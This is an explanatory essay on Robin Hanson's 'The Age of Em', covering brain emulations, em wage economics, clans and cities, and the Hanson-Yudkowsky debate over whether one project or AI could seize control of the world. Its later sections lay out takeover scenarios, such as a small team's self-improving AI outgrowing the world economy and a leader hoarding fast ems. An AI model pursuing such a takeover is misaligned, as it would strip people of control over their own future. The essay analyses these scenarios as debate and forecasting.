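# The Age of Em and the case for a future with many competing minds and no single ruler

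## Brain emulations, singletons and Hanson's scenario

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, forecasts the society that would follow if engineers learned to copy human brains into computers. He calls the copies "ems", short for brain emulations. Ems displace humans in most jobs, crowd into a few hot, dense cities and earn little more than it costs to run them. The economy may double in size every few weeks. Humans live on the margins, many of them comfortably. Large numbers of firms, cities and groups of copies compete with one another, and no single ruler governs them all.

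Hanson has argued with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether one project, or one machine, will get so far ahead that it ends up in control of the world. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both take this prospect seriously, while Hanson thinks it very unlikely.

### A mind as software

The usual reference for the underlying technology is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg and Bostrom describe scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Unlike a simulation, which reproduces only what a system does, an emulation in their sense also reproduces the internal steps by which the system does it.

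Sandberg and Bostrom define simulation and emulation formally. Let a system have a state x(t) that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for an input I, and let it produce an output g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if the same inputs, from nearly the same starting state, lead to the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its own rule of change is also f, allowing for a one-to-one relabeling of the states. This standard may be too strict for any brain emulation to meet. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until the two systems behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, which is that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done.

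To emulate a brain, builders would need a record of its parts and connections, and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbors. They would not need to know how the brain produces thought. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), the earliest version of Hanson's scenario, compares this to "porting" a program to a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she understands the language it is written in. Hanson also noted that some people will doubt whether such a model feels anything. It would act as if it did, because it would act like the original, and his economics depends only on how it acts.

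In an interview, Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson said brain emulation requires three technologies: cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and models of how every kind of brain cell processes signals. None was good enough at the time, and he thought all three probably would be within roughly a century. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide the field slightly differently, into the study of brain activity, the reconstruction of brain structure, and computational modeling.

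In Hanson's scenario, the transition to brain emulations depends on which of three required technologies comes last. If cheap computers come last, he expects a broad transition that people see coming. If scanning comes last, the transition is narrow, but people still see it coming. If cell models come last, the transition is narrow and unexpected, which is the most troubling case for anyone who expects power to stay dispersed. One of his policy recommendations is to speed up work on cell models.

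Once a mind is a file, its owner can do most of what people do with files, most importantly copy it. Loading an em's state into blank hardware creates a second em with the same memories, skills and habits, and the two begin to diverge from that moment. An employer can train one worker and then make a million copies of her. Hanson calls all the ems copied from the same human a "clan". He expects most wages to go to about a thousand highly productive clans, each known by a single name, such as "John".

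Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, probably from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. The typical working em in the book is a "kilo-em", which runs a thousand times faster than a human and lives through a subjective year in under nine hours. If the economy doubles every three weeks, a kilo-em experiences nearly sixty years between doublings. Hanson's rough guess, based on the pattern of earlier eras, is that the whole age of em might last only a year or two by the calendar, which a typical em would experience as a millennium or two.

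Ems can also afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. A saved copy is in effect a paused mind that someone can restart later. An em who retires can run very slowly at very little cost. Deletion is routine, because most of the work in Hanson's world is done by "spurs", copies that begin at the start of a workday and end or retire when it is over. He expects ems to think of a spur's end as something they will not remember, and to reserve the word "death" for other things. In 1994 Hanson had compared the loss to forgetting a party because one was too drunk. Because copying is so easy, a thief who steals one copy could make millions of slaves from it, and Hanson's ems worry a good deal about security.

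Hanson assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to redesign an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. Ems therefore have a recognizably human psychology, which is what allows an economist to analyze them at all.

### One ruler, many powers, and the sudden takeover

Hanson's scenario leaves out the outcome for which Bostrom coined the term "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

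Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or an uploaded person who had enhanced himself until he dominated everyone else. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, they would together count as one agency in his sense. So would a world in which everyone followed a single moral code that rewarded its followers and enforced itself, provided it was detailed enough to coordinate behavior across the whole society. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. Every singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as preventing arms races. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth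 will eventually form one.

This breadth makes Hanson's task harder, because showing that no single company or machine could seize the world would not rule out several of Bostrom's other routes to a singleton, including a slow, voluntary merger of governments. Hanson discusses stronger global governance, but as one of several variations on his main scenario.

The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several or many independent powers persist and none controls the rest. In a May 2015 research proposal, filed with George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*, Hanson called scenarios "unipolar" if a single actor or tight coalition dominates and "multipolar" if many independent actors have influence. Power can still be unequal in a multipolar world. Hanson readily imagines a leading nation dominating the age of em as much as Britain once dominated the industrial world, and even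 at its height Britain was far from being a singleton.

A local intelligence explosion is one way a world of many powers could become a world with one. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of it. In this scenario, a small team with an AI system starts with resources that are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, which helps the team and the system find several more. Soon the AI is better than the rest of the world combined at innovating, stealing resources, or some mix of the two. Its resources grow until it outweighs the entire world economy, and it takes over. The whole process, which Yudkowsky calls "foom", takes days to months.

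Hanson accepts that growth could be explosive but objects to the claim that it would be "local". He has himself forecast an economy that doubles every few weeks. In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he granted that smarter machines may greatly raise growth rates and that the growth may be uneven, but he could not accept that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would capture nearly all of that growth.

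### From "uploads" to "ems"

Hanson published the first version of the scenario in 1994 in the magazine *Extropy*. It began from the premise that designing intelligence from scratch might prove so hard that brain modeling would succeed first. Much of the later book is already there, including accelerated minds, teams copied together, loyal and quarrelsome families of copies, and wages that fall as copies multiply. Hanson also made a political argument that bears on the singleton question. He wrote that a ban on uploading would only delay it unless there were a world government or strong agreements among many states, because some country would eventually go ahead. Even a world government, he added, might fail to stop people from making copies in secret.

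The question of who might take over became prominent in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in a long series of blog posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky contrasted humans, who have improved their tools and science with brains that stayed the same, with an AI that could rewrite its own code. He argued that if such an AI improved its own intelligence, its progress would either stall or accelerate rapidly, depending on whether it passed a certain threshold.

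Part of Hanson's answer was a scenario about emulations, the kind of AI he felt he understood best. His post "Emulations Go Foom" describes a race to build the first working emulation, which he called a "bot". Dozens of groups try, most go broke, one succeeds, and rivals follow within about a year. In the comments Hanson suggested "ems" as a better name, and Yudkowsky agreed to use it, though he asked what had been wrong with "uploads". Hanson found it hard to see how the leader could take over the world "in the absence of a strong world government or a powerful cartel". Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, replied at once that copying a loyal mind is an excellent way to build a cartel.

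Over the following years Hanson expanded the scenario into a book. The hardback of *The Age of Em* appeared in June 2016, and a revised paperback followed in June 2018 with four new sections, 18% more text and 42% more citations.

### What the book assumes

In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Hanson described his method. He breaks the future into scenarios, defines each one by a set of assumptions, and makes predictions from those. For the age of em, the main assumption is that emulations are cheap to make. He also assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, so em labor is in high demand for a substantial period. He then applies standard results from economics and other sciences, one topic at a time, and fits the answers together. When he needs a further assumption, he picks the one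 that seems most likely or a simple one that makes the analysis tractable. His example is competitive markets with low regulation.

Hanson also looks mostly at the period after the change has settled. According to the 2015 proposal, a partial or nearly working emulation has far less economic value than a complete one, so the transition would be jerky, disruptive and especially hard to forecast. Focusing on the later period is a sensible way to make the problem tractable, but it gives little attention to the transition, when a leader would have its best chance to seize control.

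The book's future is multipolar because Hanson chose to model it that way, not because anyone inside the scenario sets out to keep power divided. The scenario has no constitution or treaty meant to prevent a singleton. In the proposal, Hanson called the book, then still in draft, a "positive" analysis of a multipolar scenario, meaning one that predicts outcomes without recommending them. He also remarked that economics mainly studies multipolar situations, so the scenario he chose suits his tools. The book's detail about em cities and careers is not evidence against a singleton, because Hanson derived it after assuming a multipolar world.

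*The Age of Em* mainly describes a competitive future rather than advocating one. When readers in 2008 objected to the treatment of ems in his account, Hanson answered that he had not been trying to make any ethical claims. In the book's closing chapters, however, he gives policy advice and concludes that the em world does well by utilitarian standards, since so many of its inhabitants would find their lives worth living. Even there, he asks readers only to try to see this world as its residents would before they disown it.

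Hanson has two main reasons for thinking that a world of many powers is the likely outcome. The first is that when capable minds are cheap to copy and many clans can enter any line of work, competition pushes wages and prices down toward cost, and only strong global coordination could stop it. The second is that no small project can improve its technology faster than everyone else combined, because progress consists mostly of many small advances, and these leak to rivals.

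## How copying minds leads to a crowded, competitive economy

### Why wages fall toward the cost of hardware

Em wages fall in Hanson's scenario because factories can make workers. A human worker takes two decades to raise and has to learn a trade individually, so a shortage of good lawyers can last for years and keep their pay high. With ems, the shortage ends as soon as someone has a spare computer to run another copy of a good lawyer.

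In his 1994 article, Hanson imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who does not care whether more people like her exist. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on what it can earn. She may agree even if the copy has to borrow the money for its brain and body, as long as its wages will cover the repayments. She keeps agreeing until contract lawyers' pay falls to the lowest income at which she would still make a copy. Even if most lawyers refuse to be copied, a few willing ones can fill the whole profession. In the end, there are more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of those working are her copies, and many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs.

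Suppose the computer, energy, cooling and communication lines for one em lawyer cost $100 a day, and law firms pay $400 a day. An investor who finances one more copy can collect up to $300 a day above its running cost, so investors finance many. The extra lawyers take on less and less valuable work, and the going wage drops to $300, then $200. Another copy still earns $100 a day above its cost at that wage, so copying continues until the wage reaches $100. If the wage slipped to $90, nobody would pay to keep the last few lawyers running, and the wage would rise back to $100.

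The figure of $100 leaves out training. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said the wage has to cover the hardware, each copy's share of the training bill, and enough profit to tempt a second capable em into the same line of work. If training a lawyer costs $5 million, and 10,000 copies each work for 100 days, training adds $5 a day. If a second clan needs to expect another $5 a day in profit before it will risk training for the same work, the wage settles at about $110 a day.

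It is uncertain how far wages would exceed the cost of hardware. Hanson estimates that almost all wages would be within roughly a factor of four of that cost once there are 1,000 scanned humans competing for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. When a reviewer asked for a more exact figure, he guessed that wages would typically be 10% above subsistence, with variation between individuals. An em could afford a good deal of leisure if paid four times its running costs, but very little at 10% above them.

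The same process removes most of the pay gap between occupations. In a passage from the book quoted in an Econlib review, Hanson gives the example of lawyers and janitors. Employers today limit how many lawyers they hire because lawyers are expensive. A brilliant em costs no more to copy than a dull one, so in the em economy employers hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, at similar pay. Hanson says all this requires that enough ems be willing to copy themselves to fill new openings, and that ems have not organized to avoid competing with one another.

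A government could try to hold wages up. Hanson told io9 that a minimum wage would put the places that adopted it at a disadvantage. He also said employers would evade it with hidden copies of themselves, so enforcement might have to be draconian. He thinks strong global limits on copying would work, but only with a level of surveillance that would be hard to manage.

### How a small advantage takes a whole occupation

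Cheap copying can also leave the second-best worker with no clients. Suppose lawyers from two clans, Ann and Bea, each cost $105 a day to run and train. A Bea checks 100 documents a day and an Ann checks 103. Bea must charge at least $1.05 a document to cover her costs. At that price an Ann would earn $108.15 a day, so she can charge slightly less than Bea, still cover her own costs, and take every client. A human Ann would run out of time and leave the remaining clients to Bea, but the Ann clan can make enough copies to serve them all.

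Hanson expects the best person in the world at a task to be just over 3% more productive than the second best. In Overcoming Bias' *Boost For Being Best*, a draft of new text for the paperback, he treats ability as normally distributed and calculates the gaps between the top performers among 10 billion people. On average, the best is about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean and about 0.147 standard deviations above the runner-up. Combined with the spread of wages today, this also makes the best person four to five times as productive as the median person and 5% more productive than the third best.

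The best clan can earn a premium equal to its lead over the runner-up, since employers would switch if it charged more. If the clan spent the whole premium on time off, each member would get about 20 extra minutes a day. Hanson thinks this is an underestimate, partly because extreme ability is probably more common than a normal distribution implies. If the best two clans agreed on wages while the third still competed hard, he calculates that they could take 30 and 10 extra minutes, instead of 20 and none. A cartel of two therefore gains little while a third clan of nearly equal skill stays outside it. Including the third and fourth clans would increase the gain.

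In the comments on Overcoming Bias, one reader doubted that a clan could keep its members' wages above subsistence. The reader argued that an em facing deletion will work for a cent less than her copy, and the copy will then undercut her, until the wage equals the price of the computing time. Hanson replied that a clan pays for its members' training and marketing and takes a share of their wages by contract, so members are not free to accept a subsistence wage. The reader asked who would hold an em to such a contract when she had nothing left to lose. Hanson answered that clans without effective contracts go bankrupt, so only those with them survive.

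In Hanson's scenario, clans of copies compete with each other, but power within a clan works more like central planning. He raised this possibility in 1994, when he compared trained uploads to software, which companies sell for much more than the cost of making another copy to recover the cost of developing it. He wrote that some families of copies might want to centralize decisions about how many copies to make, so as to control prices.

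### A model of growth with machine workers

Years before the book, Hanson put the wage argument into a standard growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. The model covers any machines that can do human jobs, not just brain emulations.

Economists have long disagreed about whether machines raise or lower wages, and Hanson's model allows for both. A machine that takes over a job substitutes for the person who did it, but it also complements workers in other jobs, because doing one job better makes the others worth more. Human wages rise while machines do only a few jobs, because the complementary effect is larger, and fall once machines can do most jobs and the substitution effect becomes larger.

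In the simplest version, output is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to that input. If α is 0.25, for example, 1% more labor gives about 0.25% more output. Hanson sets the exponents to add up to less than one, so that doubling every input less than doubles output. Labor is L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines that can replace them. A computer costs P, whether it is used as an ordinary computer or as a worker.

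Investors put their money where it earns most. At first computers are so expensive that a machine worker would earn its owner less than an ordinary computer does, so nobody builds one and U is zero. The human wage is then αY/H, which rises with output per person, as it has for two centuries. As P falls, machine workers eventually become as good an investment as ordinary computers. From then on,

wage = (I + p) · P

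where I is the interest rate and p is the rate at which computer prices are falling. The owner has to earn interest on the machine, plus enough to make up for its loss of value. If I and p hold steady, the wage falls exactly as fast as P does. When computer prices halve every two years, wages halve every two years too, for humans and machines alike.

Growth speeds up for a related reason. Write a for the growth rate of general technology and h for that of the human population. Steady growth before machine workers is

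(a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

and with them it is

(a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

The second formula no longer includes the slow growth of the human population, and labor now expands as computers get cheaper. Hanson uses values he considers conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, technology improving by 1% a year, population growing by 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years, which makes p about 35%. With these values, the first formula gives growth of 4.3% a year, which doubles the economy every 16 years, and the second gives 45%, which doubles it every 18 months.

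Workers do not get richer from this, because the machine population grows faster than output, so income per machine keeps falling. Humans as a group can still get richer if they keep a constant share of all capital, including machine workers or the debts those workers owe. Their income then grows with the economy, even as their wages shrink to almost nothing.

Hanson then varies the assumptions. Some customers may always want a human to serve them, for status. If such jobs keep labor's exponent at 0.05 for humans alone, human wages rise with output again, and the economy doubles every 27 months. In another version, computers take over jobs one at a time, starting where the human advantage is smallest. Machines could still go from a quarter of all job types to three-quarters in four years if the human advantage at the 75th-percentile job is three times that at the 25th and output per human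 is growing by 22% a year.

The size of the acceleration depends a lot on how technology improves. When Hanson lets technology improve with production experience, instead of at a fixed yearly rate, a tiny shift of work to machines (lowering the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241) cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. If the exponent falls to 0.24, growth keeps accelerating and never settles at a steady rate. The prediction that wages fall is less sensitive to such assumptions, and it isn't limited to emulations. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar case for any AI that can do all human work, starting from the fact that production needs some scarce inputs that nobody can expand quickly.

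But the model doesn't show who would end up in charge. Hanson assumes that wages are competitive and that investors even out returns, and he does not model firms or clans. His equations would be the same whether the machine workers had a million owners or a single owner who paid competitive wages.

Hanson estimated growth differently for The Age of Em. In a passage quoted in a Slate Star Codex review, he estimates that today's machine shops and factories take roughly one to three months to make machines equal in quantity, quality and value to their own. An economy whose workers are also made in factories could double about that fast, or faster with further innovation. He combines this estimate with the trend across earlier eras of growth to get a doubling time of a month or so, perhaps only weeks. Most of the growth comes from adding ems, and Hanson concludes that innovation matters less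 to them than it does to people today.

### Clans, firms and dense cities

Hanson estimates that about a thousand clans would dominate, but his figure has varied. Hanson (2012), in the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, suggested perhaps 300, and he later told the Los Angeles Review of Books that a few hundred human types would supply most of the global labor market. The introduction to *The Age of Em* puts the total population at many billions, perhaps trillions, so an average clan could have a billion members. Everyone would know the common types. An em meeting a particular George for the first time would already know George's history and what he is like to work with.

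This familiarity favors clans that are already large, since employers and colleagues prefer types they know. Clans also do much of what families, banks and unions do now. Members borrow and invest through their clan, which also negotiates their wages and buys things for them. The clan is legally liable for what its members do, so it has good reason to police them. It can advise a member on a career or a marriage by checking how the same choice turned out for thousands of other copies.

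Firms are separate from clans and hire from many of them. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, clans specialize in certain kinds of work, and a work team combines members of several clans who have proved effective together. An employer who finds a very good team copies the whole team. Clans buy shares in the firms where their members work, and put their reputations behind them. Hanson expects this to create trust between clans and firms, and to give employees less reason to game their evaluations.

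Em firms are larger than today's, mainly because one fast manager can do the work of many. Hanson described a firm of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates. The top three levels contain 21 managers, who spend most of their time in meetings. An em firm could replace all 21 with one manager who runs 21 times faster, which would eliminate the meetings among them. Subordinates would speed up while talking to him.

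Ems crowd into cities for the reason people do, which is that they gain from being near one another. Human cities stop growing when travel across them becomes too slow and expensive. Ems meet in virtual reality without moving their brains, so congestion hardly limits them. What does is the time a signal takes to travel, which a faster mind notices over a shorter distance. Hanson's examples give these approximate limits:

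| Speed relative to a human | Calendar time for one subjective year | Farthest distance for a natural virtual meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | across the Earth |
| 16 | 3 weeks | 1,000 km |
| 256 | 34 hours | 60 km |
| 1,000 | 9 hours | 15 km |
| 16 million | 2 seconds | 1 m |

Hanson expects the typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human, within a factor of four. One reason is that an em at that speed can work with anyone in a large city, while a much faster em would have few colleagues within reach. A much slower em would see her job change before her career was over, since even at a thousand times human speed a subjective century takes about five weeks, in which the economy roughly doubles. Bosses and software engineers run faster than most. Speeds cluster into classes because ems want to match the people they deal with, and each class develops its own culture.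 The faster classes have higher status and take the most expensive sites, mostly in the city center.

Speed also makes long trips unattractive. Goods shipped long distances may lose much of their value because the economy changes before they arrive, so cities make most things locally. This leads to a handful of very large, hot city-states, where pipes for cooling and transport take up about half the volume.

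### How clans, firms and cities govern themselves

Hanson assumes that clans, firms and cities compete, that better-run ones grow, and that institutions that work well therefore spread. He doesn't propose a constitution for the em world, but asks which institutions might spread this way. Several of his answers are ideas he has also promoted for human societies.

Clans are the easiest groups to govern because their members all share one personality. Hanson expects the em world to select for people who are good at governing copies of themselves and being governed by them. For harder choices, clans and cities may use decision markets. Speculators bet on what some measure of success, such as a firm's profit, would be under each option, and the organization commits to the option with the best forecast. Cities can allocate land, power and cooling through combinatorial auctions, in which bidders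 name a price for a whole bundle, such as a site and the cooling it needs, so that they don't risk winning only part of what they want.

Giving each em one vote would fail because anyone could quickly make a thousand new voters. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed, so that splitting a given amount of computing power among more ems would gain no extra votes, though officials would have to monitor ems intrusively to enforce this. He expects politics to continue, and shifting coalitions of clans may dominate both firms and cities, at a high cost in lobbying. Clans will favor their own members more than families do now, so ems would need strong rules against nepotism.

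Some of the tools that help firms would also help a dictator. Hanson says strong central rulers are more feasible among ems than among humans. A ruler can run faster than everyone else and put copies of himself in the posts that require the most trust. He can also reassure doubters with what Hanson calls a "safe", a sealed computer that holds a copy of the ruler and a copy of a citizen. The ruler's copy reveals everything to the citizen's copy, and only a yes or no comes out, so the citizen learns whether she would approve without learning any secrets. Competition between cities might restrain such rulers, but not in a city with no serious rival.

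### Why few clans need not mean a monopoly

Labor is already highly concentrated if a thousand clans supply it for a world of trillions, and it is more concentrated within a single occupation. Hanson still expects no monopoly, for reasons he gives in *The Future of Inequality* on Overcoming Bias. Data on 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods showed that a few big brands held most of the market in most product categories, though no share exceeded 75%. Across the whole economy, however, firms were spread fairly evenly over every size from small to enormous. Hanson infers that firms suffer when they try to handle too many categories. He expects em labor to look similar, with a few clans dominating each occupation, but thinks that probably no single clan, firm, city or nation would hold more than a third of its respective total. In a world that large, he writes, "even great concentration is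 consistent with robust competition".

Part of this argument can be proved. If two clans can do a job, do not collude, and pay the same for hardware, the better one cannot charge more than the price at which the other would step in, even if the better clan ends up doing all the work, as Ann did. One serious rival per occupation is enough to keep the price down, provided the rival can recover the cost of training. It can also be proved that wages fall toward the cost of hardware, given free copying and no cartel. But both results assume that rivals exist, and neither guarantees that they will continue to exist.

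Hanson's thousand clans can survive only if different people are best at different things. In a human economy, comparative advantage protects less able workers. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires him because her own hours are limited. Copying removes that protection. If Ann were the best at both law and plumbing, copies of her would do both jobs, because a computer's owner would earn more by running a copy of Ann than a copy of anyone else. Different people probably are best at different things, since skill depends so much on particular talents and long practice, but this is a claim about human ability and doesn't follow from market theory.

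Having members at rival firms may also limit a clan's power. A clan that supplies most of the world's accountants will have members at competing companies, and each member will have a team to be loyal to. But Hanson's other expectations weaken this check. He thinks clans will avoid having their members argue or compete, to preserve unity, and will bargain over wages collectively and own parts of the firms that employ them. Such a clan would have strong reason to soften competition between its employers. People disagree about how far copies would put their clan first.

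The cost of running a large, varied organization is the weakest support for the case. In the same post, Hanson remarks that if a new management trick let firms handle diverse products better, firms worldwide might merge into a few big ones. The manager who runs 21 times faster looks very much like such a trick. Hanson expects em firms to have higher market shares than today's firms, though with lower markups. In *Variations*, a late chapter of the book, he adds that the top clans will slowly gain a larger share of both jobs and capital as the era goes on. Typical ems run so fast that even slow trends have a lot of time to take effect.

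The limit of a third is also a judgement, and not an especially reassuring one, because three clans with just under a third each would satisfy it. Competition is one of Hanson's starting assumptions, but he told an audience in 2012 that he was not denying there would be concentrations of power.

### What humans live on

Humans cannot live on wages in this world. An employer will not pay a human more than it costs to rent an em who does the same work better, and that cost is far below what a human needs for food and housing. A few humans might still find work as servants to rich humans who want the status of having human staff.

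Everyone else has to live on property, such as shares, bonds, real estate or patents. Those who own some do very well at first. If the economy doubles every month and a portfolio keeps pace, $10,000 becomes about $41 million in a year. Human wealth rises fast even as its share of total wealth shrinks. Hanson compares humans to today's retirees, who no longer produce much but keep what they own. This depends on ems continuing to respect human property. Reason also describes a later stage in which ems, with their quicker minds, outcompete human investors, and resources flow toward the firms and institutions that ems control.

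People who own nothing when the ems arrive are much worse off. Hanson told io9 that they "may or may not get charity from other humans", and that charity from ems might be an offer to become an em.

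## Hanson's case that no single project would take over

Hanson thinks the first team to build a working em would have only a short lead. If the team could keep its method secret and use its ems to pull further ahead, it might own the whole em economy from the start, with no competition to keep wages and prices down.

### Tools that improve tools

In November 2008 Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and improves so quickly that it more or less takes over the world. In *Engelbart as UberTool?*, Hanson (2008) then described Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer and the person he knew of who had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help people build better ones. His team developed the mouse and a working hypertext system, and in 1968 gave a famous demonstration to a thousand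 computer professionals. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed.

Engelbart had most of the right ideas, and Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. The tools Engelbart's team built do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools.

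Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI. The comparison is fairer when applied to ems, which Yudkowsky himself described as people in silicon instead of carbon who would find their own brains hard to modify.

### The race to build the first em

"Emulations Go Foom" begins with investors' incentives to fund the first em. An em that costs more to run than any human earns has little direct value, but Hanson thinks the exclusive right to make one that costs less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Society might gain from spending a trillion dollars on a project with a 1% chance of success. Private investors would not fund it, because they would capture only a small part of the gain and because so many plausible-sounding people make crazy claims that no one with a trillion dollars would trust one of them.

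Hanson expects dozens of groups to try once a 1% chance of winning costs less than a billion dollars. If the prize is $5 trillion, that chance is worth $50 billion on average, or fifty times a billion-dollar stake. Investors would enter even if they thought copycats would probably profit more than they would.

In another post that month, Hanson listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor in a race beats the others. With more competitors, the best has a smaller lead over the second best but a larger lead over the average. Leaks, shared technical standards and reliance on one another's products also reduce the best competitor's lead. Unequal resources increase it, as do early wins that make later wins easier (cumulative advantage) and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output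 becomes an input to its own further work. He said he focused mostly on this and on cumulative advantage. The two men therefore largely agreed on which factors would decide the race, but disagreed about how strong each would be.

In Hanson's scenario, few investors tolerate a decade of losses, so most projects fail, and the others learn from those failures what not to try. Eventually one project makes an em that is clearly sane and cooperative. If there were many different ways to emulate a brain, rivals would have to retool before they could copy the leader's method. But Hanson couldn't imagine that many approaches, and he expected news of a success to attract enormous investment, so he doubted the leader could be much more than a year ahead. His estimate is a guess about a technology that did not exist, and it depends on the news getting out.

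The leader then works mainly on making its em cheaper. Its engineers try many shortcuts, checking each time that the em stays sane. Hanson expects that they will easily cut the cost by several factors of ten, and that further savings will then quickly become hard to find. A few key insights bring large savings, but most of the progress comes from many small ones.

Yudkowsky doubted that engineers could cut the cost of running an em a thousandfold without understanding how it works. If they did understand it that well, he thought, they could also upgrade its mind, and they would no longer just be running ordinary people more cheaply. Hanson replied that his baseline was the first em, which would probably reproduce the brain in far more detail than necessary. This is a reasonable answer, because removing needless detail takes less understanding than redesigning a mind, but it applies only while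 there is needless detail left to remove.

### Why the leader would sell

Hanson expects some project to start selling ems once they cost well below the wages of a profession whose members are available for scanning. Selling makes leaks more likely, but he thinks the revenue would be irresistible. The revenue would come gradually, since the seller might need months or years to win regulatory approval, learn how to market ems, and wait for customers to reorganize their workplaces around them. Different projects might be the first to make an em, the first to sell one, and the first to make ems really cheap. Success would also depend on thousands of production details and on relations with suppliers, distributors and regulators.

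A project that kept its ems to itself would also miss what customers could teach it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that most of the small gains in a complex product come from the people who build and use it, not from research labs. The more people use something, the more it tends to improve.

Yudkowsky objected that the leader can use its own ems as researchers. It gets them "wholesale instead of retail", he wrote, so whoever has the cheapest ems also gets the cheapest research, and its advantage keeps growing. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost. Suppose an em engineer costs its maker $100 a day to run and rents for $400 a day. A rival pays $400 to rent the engineer for a day. The maker gives up $400 in rent each day it keeps the engineer for its own research, so the research costs both firms the same. Hanson added that if buying from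 yourself at cost were a big advantage, firms would join large cooperatives to do it, but that conglomerates usually become more efficient when they break up.

The argument is correct if ems are for rent. If the leader rents none out, there is no market price, and its rivals have to use human engineers. James Miller, another participant in the debate, pointed out that a firm that is behind can raise all the money it wants as long as investors expect it to profit eventually. But the firm couldn't use that money to hire em engineers if the leader kept them all. So Hanson's case depends on his prediction that the leader will start renting out ems early. Shulman thought the leader would do better to wait, since even a short calendar lead gives fast ems centuries of research time. He also wrote an equation for how quickly they could improve their own design.

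Hanson's conclusion also assumes no strong world government or powerful cartel. He does not defend this assumption in the post, though in the comments he doubts that copies would be cooperative enough to support a strong cartel. He also concedes that the leader might make many trillions more than its rivals, a fortune far larger than Bill Gates's. He expects self-interest to discourage the winners from "capricious devastation". But he compares a leading nation's position to British supremacy, and many of the people who lived under it had little say in how Britain ruled them.

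### Leaks between groups, and between species

Humans are the obvious precedent for a takeover. One species of ape, with a brain not very different from a chimpanzee's, came to control the fate of all the others. Hanson accepts this and says it happened because innovations could not easily cross from one species to another. In *A History Of Foom*, he says the most direct cause of faster human growth was culture, a strong ability to copy others that let useful habits accumulate without genetic change. Chimpanzees are good at culture compared with most animals, but not good enough to sustain that kind of growth or to pick up what humans learned.

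Farming and industry spread differently. Hunters could learn to farm, and countries without factories could build them or trade with countries that had them. According to the interview notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), Hanson thinks that for most of human history an innovation has given its inventors a significant but not decisive advantage, because others copied or complemented it fairly quickly. Europeans were better than their contemporaries at producing new knowledge during the Industrial Revolution, but they still needed to trade with people who were superior in other areas, and their innovations spread through that trade. Hanson concludes that an AI could take over only if it didn't need to trade or cooperate with anyone in any domain.

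Hanson had given three reasons for these shrinking leads in *Outside View of Singularity*, a blog post from June 2008:

- When groups cannot share information, a new idea spreads only if the people who have it displace the people who don't. As sharing gets easier, there is less displacement.
- It is harder to displace people you depend on. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, because the region's economies were so closely connected. Western Europe as a whole gained more on outsiders.
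- The economy now doubles within fewer generations, so an early lead has fewer generations in which to compound.

The argument about generations may not apply to ems. If a human generation lasts 25 years, the hunting economy took about 9,000 generations to double and the farming economy about 36, while the industrial economy doubles in less than one. Ems can copy themselves almost at once, so a month-long doubling could span many em generations. Hanson acknowledged that this argument was sensitive to changes in generation times, and thought the other two arguments rested on more robust trends.

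The example of Western Europe suggests that a single lab would struggle to leave its neighbors behind. But the region as a whole pulled far ahead of the rest of the world and stayed there for a long time, and a group of connected firms in one country might do the same with ems.

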